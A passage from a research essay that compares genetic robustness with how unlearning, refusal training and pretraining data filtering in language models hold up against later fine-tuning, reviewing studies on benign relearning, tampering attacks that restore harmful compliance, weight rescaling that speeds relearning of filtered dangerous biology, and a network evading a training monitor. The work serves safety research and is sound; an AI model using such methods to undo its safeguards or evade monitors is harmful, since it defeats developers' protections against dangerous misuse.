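| Canalization | Small edits have almost no effect, and the effect appears suddenly beyond some size | The effect grows steadily from the smallest edits onwards |
| Transcriptional adaptation | Two edits that reduce the behaviour equally but differ in form provoke different responses | The response is the same whatever the form of the edit |
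| Compensatory evolution | A deleted behaviour returns only while training demand for it persists | The behaviour returns under training that does not reward it, and does not appear in a model that never had it |

### Removing every route

The name-moving heads in GPT-2 small support the degeneracy prediction, since removing them did much more damage when their backups were also removed. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found a similar problem with deleting directions. Researchers often fit a probe to find the direction that carries some piece of information, delete that direction, and conclude from a small drop in performance that the model didn't need the information. Jiang fitted a new probe after each deletion, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case, even after Jiang had deleted all the directions the first probe used.

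Jiang then deleted one set of directions after another and compared the damage with the damage from random deletions of the same size. Representations that had looked irrelevant accounted for most of the task performance. Copies of the same information within one layer are closer to redundancy than to degeneracy, but a developer faces the same difficulty with both. The test covers only information that a linear probe can read.

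Removing every route can damage other abilities. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, removed knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking from three small language models. They first ranked the models' modules by how much each contributed to the correct answers. In Qwen3-8B, the top fifth of the modules accounted for about 58% of the total effect and the top two fifths for about 79%, with the rest spread across many minor contributors. When Das and Roy let the edit change 1% of the weights, the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. At 5%, it kept 91.8% and lost only a little more of the dangerous knowledge.

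### Small edits and large ones

The same experiment gives evidence against the canalization prediction that the score would stay flat until the edit reached a threshold and then fall suddenly. The unedited model answered 62.1% of the dangerous-knowledge questions correctly. Its score fell to 53.7% when the edit could change 0.1% of the weights, to 41.2% at 1% and to 38.8% at 5%. More than a third of the total drop came with the smallest edit, and nine tenths of it had come by 1%.

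An average over many questions could still hide a threshold for each one. The questions have four options, so a model that knows a share *s* of the answers and guesses the rest scores

*s* + (1 − *s*)/4

A score of 41.2% could mean either that the model has fully retained about 22% of the answers and lost the rest, or that it has retained partial knowledge of nearly all of them. This difference matters to developers because a model that still answers a fifth of the dangerous questions reliably may be more useful to an attacker than one that answers none of them reliably.

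There is some evidence of thresholds for individual prompts. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers gradually changed an early activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed at first, then shifted sharply at a boundary. The boundaries became sharper as models trained for longer or grew larger. This looks more like canalization than the gradual response in the dose experiments on ablated heads. But the disturbance was temporary and affected one prompt, so the result does not show that a small lasting edit to the weights would have no effect.

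### Equal effects, different responses

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained two networks with very different histories to behave alike. They first trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a randomly initialized network to reproduce the same outputs.

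Finally, they trained all three on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did, while the new network learned it at about the oracle's speed. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern. Before this training, Korean would have seemed equally absent from all three in tests of their outputs alone.

Unlearning methods differ in a similar way. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two versions of an unlearned model with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten material. The version with an additional safeguard recovered less of that material when researchers retrained it. Das and Roy's localised edit lowered Qwen3-8B's scores to 38.9%, and a cruder method that changed the whole model lowered them to 39.8%. The localised edit slowed later recovery more, but strong enough retraining still restored part of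 the knowledge.

These results fit the transcriptional adaptation prediction, but they are not good evidence that networks have such a mechanism. The differences appeared during retraining. Gradient descent can explain them because the bilingual model's weights still held much of what the model needed for Korean. A counterpart to the zebrafish response would have to appear before any further training.

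Whichever mechanism is at work, a developer cannot judge how durable an edit is from the edited model's behaviour at release. As a remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest unlearning a capability and then training a fresh network to copy the unlearned model. The fresh network acquires the wanted behaviour but few of the traces of the unwanted one that remain hidden in the unlearned model. In a version that needs less computation, they partly randomise the unlearned model's weights and then train it on its outputs from before the randomisation. At its strongest setting, this version matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

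### One edit, three training sets

The compensatory evolution prediction is about the data that follow an edit. Consider again the network whose correct output was *k* + 2*x*, where *x* is the feature that the developer deletes. With the projection in place, the network outputs *k*. Suppose three people each take a copy and train it for ten updates with a step size of 0.1, keeping the projection fixed:

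| Later data | Correct output | E(*δx*) just after the edit | Output after ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | *k* | 0 | *k* |
| Demanding | *k* + 2*x* | −2 | 1.18*k* + 1.77*x* |
| Contradicting | *k* − 2*x* | +2 | 1.18*k* − 1.77*x* |

Training on neutral data leaves the network as it was, and training on demanding data rebuilds *x* as before. Training on contradicting data rewards the opposite of the old behaviour, as when a developer deletes a model's knowledge of a subject and then trains it to refuse questions about that subject. The network must represent *x* to respond to it in the opposite way, so *x* returns as fast as it does with demanding data.

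Someone who tested only the third copy's behaviour would conclude that the edit had become stronger, but a probe would find the feature again. Restoring the old behaviour in this small network would now take a larger change, because the reliance on *x* would have to rise from −1.77 instead of from 0. A large model could be different, because recognising a dangerous subject may take many layers of computation, but once a model can do that, changing its response may take very little training.

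Real fine-tuning sets usually mix demanding and neutral examples. If 5% are demanding, E(*δx*) starts at −0.1 and the network settles at an output of *k* + 0.1*x*, with a twentieth of its original reliance on *x*. A linear network can only average over the two kinds of example, whereas a language model can respond differently to each. This may be how a few hundred example refusals restored so much refusal in the steered models.

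In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a real model. They used three unlearning methods, including their own, K-FADE, to reduce a 7-billion-parameter model's score on dangerous biology from 64% to about 30%, where guessing gives 25%. They then briefly trained the unlearned models on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or some of the unlearned material.

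Nearly all of the lost performance returned within 200 updates. With the two older methods, even training on the Wikipedia text restored the original score. K-FADE withstood the Wikipedia text best but failed when the later data were biology papers.

The recovery on Wikipedia text would contradict the prediction if these edits had deleted the knowledge, but they probably only suppressed it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text on dangerous biology with a model trained on everything and then edited by circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Later training on Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not improve the filtered models' scores. The Wikipedia text therefore did not teach the subject and must have restored access to knowledge that circuit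 breaking had left in place. This effect, called benign relearning, has also been seen in other unlearned models.

In genetic terms, such edits are closer to knockdowns than knockouts, and their effect wears off. The prediction about training demand applies only to behaviour that an edit has deleted.

A model that keeps an edit through neutral training may still lose it through tampering. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that had unlearned facts about invented people and were then trained on facts they were meant to keep, on the forgotten facts, or on both. Training on both restored the most forgotten content for every unlearning method. Some models seemed robust when trained only on the facts they were meant to keep, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the training data included it.

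### Resistance to deliberate tampering

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They tuned each attack to each model and rejected any result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Another model rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing.

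For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable. Training on harmless data also made the models more likely to help with harmful requests, though less so than malicious training did.

How well a defence works can depend on the kind of training that follows it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one defence reduced the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious tampering was 0.85 with or without it. A different defence lowered the worst score by 0.12 but cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Some defences worked against a weak attack that used little training and very little harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one of them against this attack, the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to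 0.07. Against the full attack, none of the defences tuned this way kept the score below 0.82.

All of these safeguards concern refusal, so the models already knew how to give the harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues did not focus on models that lack the relevant knowledge, and their results are not evidence that removing a capability fails as easily.

Hossain and colleagues write that developers of defences report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, whereas outside testers find that the best methods last only several hundred. Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. Casper and colleagues, whom Hossain and colleagues cite for the comparison, count the developers' claims in training examples and the outside results in steps. With 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples would be 625 steps.

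Differences in units explain only part of the gap. Several defences were designed against weaker attacks than outsiders use, and an attack that fails with some settings can succeed with others. As with the mutant mice that had to swim, the original tests covered too few conditions.

### Applying an edit again

A developer who still controls the weights can also repeat an edit after fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues store the difference that unlearning made to the weights and add it to the fine-tuned model:

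new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

For example, if unlearning lowered a weight from 5 to 3 and fine-tuning then raised it to 4.5, reapplying the unlearning update subtracts 2 again and gives 2.5. This takes almost no compute compared with repeating the unlearning. Reapplying the update restored part of the lost unlearning effect, even in models that had trained directly on the dangerous material, and K-FADE's update worked better than those of the other two methods.

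The result also implies that the fine-tuned models still produce the knowledge using at least some of the machinery that the old update disrupts, since the update would have no effect on a model that had come to rely on completely different weights. The effect may be incomplete because other parts of the model partly compensate, or because the old update no longer matches the changed weights well. Either way, the method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and keeps the weights, but anyone who has downloaded a model can choose not to apply the update.

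### Leaving little to recover

Filtering the pretraining data is meant to prevent a capability from forming, so that later training has nothing to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed 8–9% of the documents, including many harmless ones, without measurable damage to unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the excluded subject, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

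Filtering individual tokens can remove even more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the largest models trained with token filtering performed on the excluded subject as if they had used less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, they performed as if they had used about 1/30. These figures measure how little the models learned initially, not how long they would take to catch up.

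A model can cheaply learn what was filtered out of its pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences that excluded viral proteins. When they later trained these models on the missing proteins, performance reached the level of unfiltered models. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, needed at most about 80 dollars of computing time. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this later training took less than half a percent of the computation used to pretrain that model.

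Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' test would also cost less than 100 dollars. Finding the data may be a larger obstacle for a tamperer, because only examples that contain the missing knowledge can create training demand. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset and questions used in such tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Viral protein sequences are easier to get because public databases already hold them.

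Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage.

Filtering also does not work equally well for both aims of a safety edit. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it can durably limit knowledge of whole scientific fields but not dispositions such as toxicity or refusal. A likely reason is that a field consists of many facts, while a model can learn to comply with harmful requests from a few examples, using abilities it has already learned from ordinary text.

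Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtered models recover slowly because they lack knowledge. Training speed depends on how the weights are scaled as well as on what the network computes. Suppose a network multiplies two weights. The product is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 4 and ¼. A small gradient step changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second. The second network therefore starts out learning about eight times as fast, even though both initially compute the same function.

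Rosati and colleagues rescaled weights in O'Brien and colleagues' models in this way, without changing what the models computed. After 293 updates on dangerous biology questions, the rescaled filtered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for the original filtered model and 68.9% for the original unfiltered model. A different rescaling slowed the unfiltered model's learning, and it needed 225 updates to reach 60% instead of 125. The original filtered model needed 150.

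They suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance once scaling is taken into account, but this goes further than their evidence. They compare a rescaled filtered model with an ordinary unfiltered one, so the comparison does not show which would recover faster if each had its most favourable scaling. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model reached 54%, below the unfiltered model's 60%. The results also come from three short runs per model and varied considerably.

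They make a stronger theoretical point by constructing a model that contains no information about a task but can still learn it in a single update. Similarly, the rebuilding equation allows a new encoding to grow at full speed from zero. Removing knowledge takes away a shortcut to recovery, but it cannot guarantee that recovery will be slow.

### The case against the biological comparison

A sceptic could accept all of this evidence and still see no use for the biology. The most successful prediction, that recovery occurs only when training requires it, follows from the gradient equations alone. The canalization prediction did poorly, and the results that fit transcriptional adaptation have a simpler explanation. Biology also has no close equivalent of a tamperer who studies the edit and chooses both the data and the scale of the weights to defeat it.

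The comparison can also encourage people to think of training as if it had aims. Words such as "heal" and "resist" suggest that a network tries to get its old behaviour back. When a network escapes a monitor during training, Fel and colleagues call it "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation", because "obfuscation" implies an intent to hide. They write that they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation". In their account, the gradient goes around a constraint because the loss still falls in that direction.

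The objection about aims applies less to evolution than to healing. Selection has no goal either, and yeast missing a gene recovered growth, often without recovering the gene's function. Someone thinking of that case is less likely to assume that a network will return to its original state. The nearest biological equivalent of the tamperer is an experimenter who withholds a nutrient so that only cells that regain a lost ability can grow. The comparison is incomplete, but the experimenter's choice of which nutrient to withhold does correspond to the tamperer's choice of data.

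The comparison with biology is useful mainly because geneticists have already made many of the mistakes that people who edit networks can make, and have developed controls for them. They test reagents in animals that lack the target, delete suspected substitute genes together, and evolve several populations alongside healthy controls. The equivalent for an edited model would be to retrain several copies and compare them with unedited models and models that never had the behaviour. Few of the experiments on safety edits do all of this.

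Biological data cannot predict how long an edit to a network will last, because there is no way to convert generations of yeast into weight updates. A developer who needs to know has to measure it on the model in question, using the kind of later training that the edit is supposed to survive.
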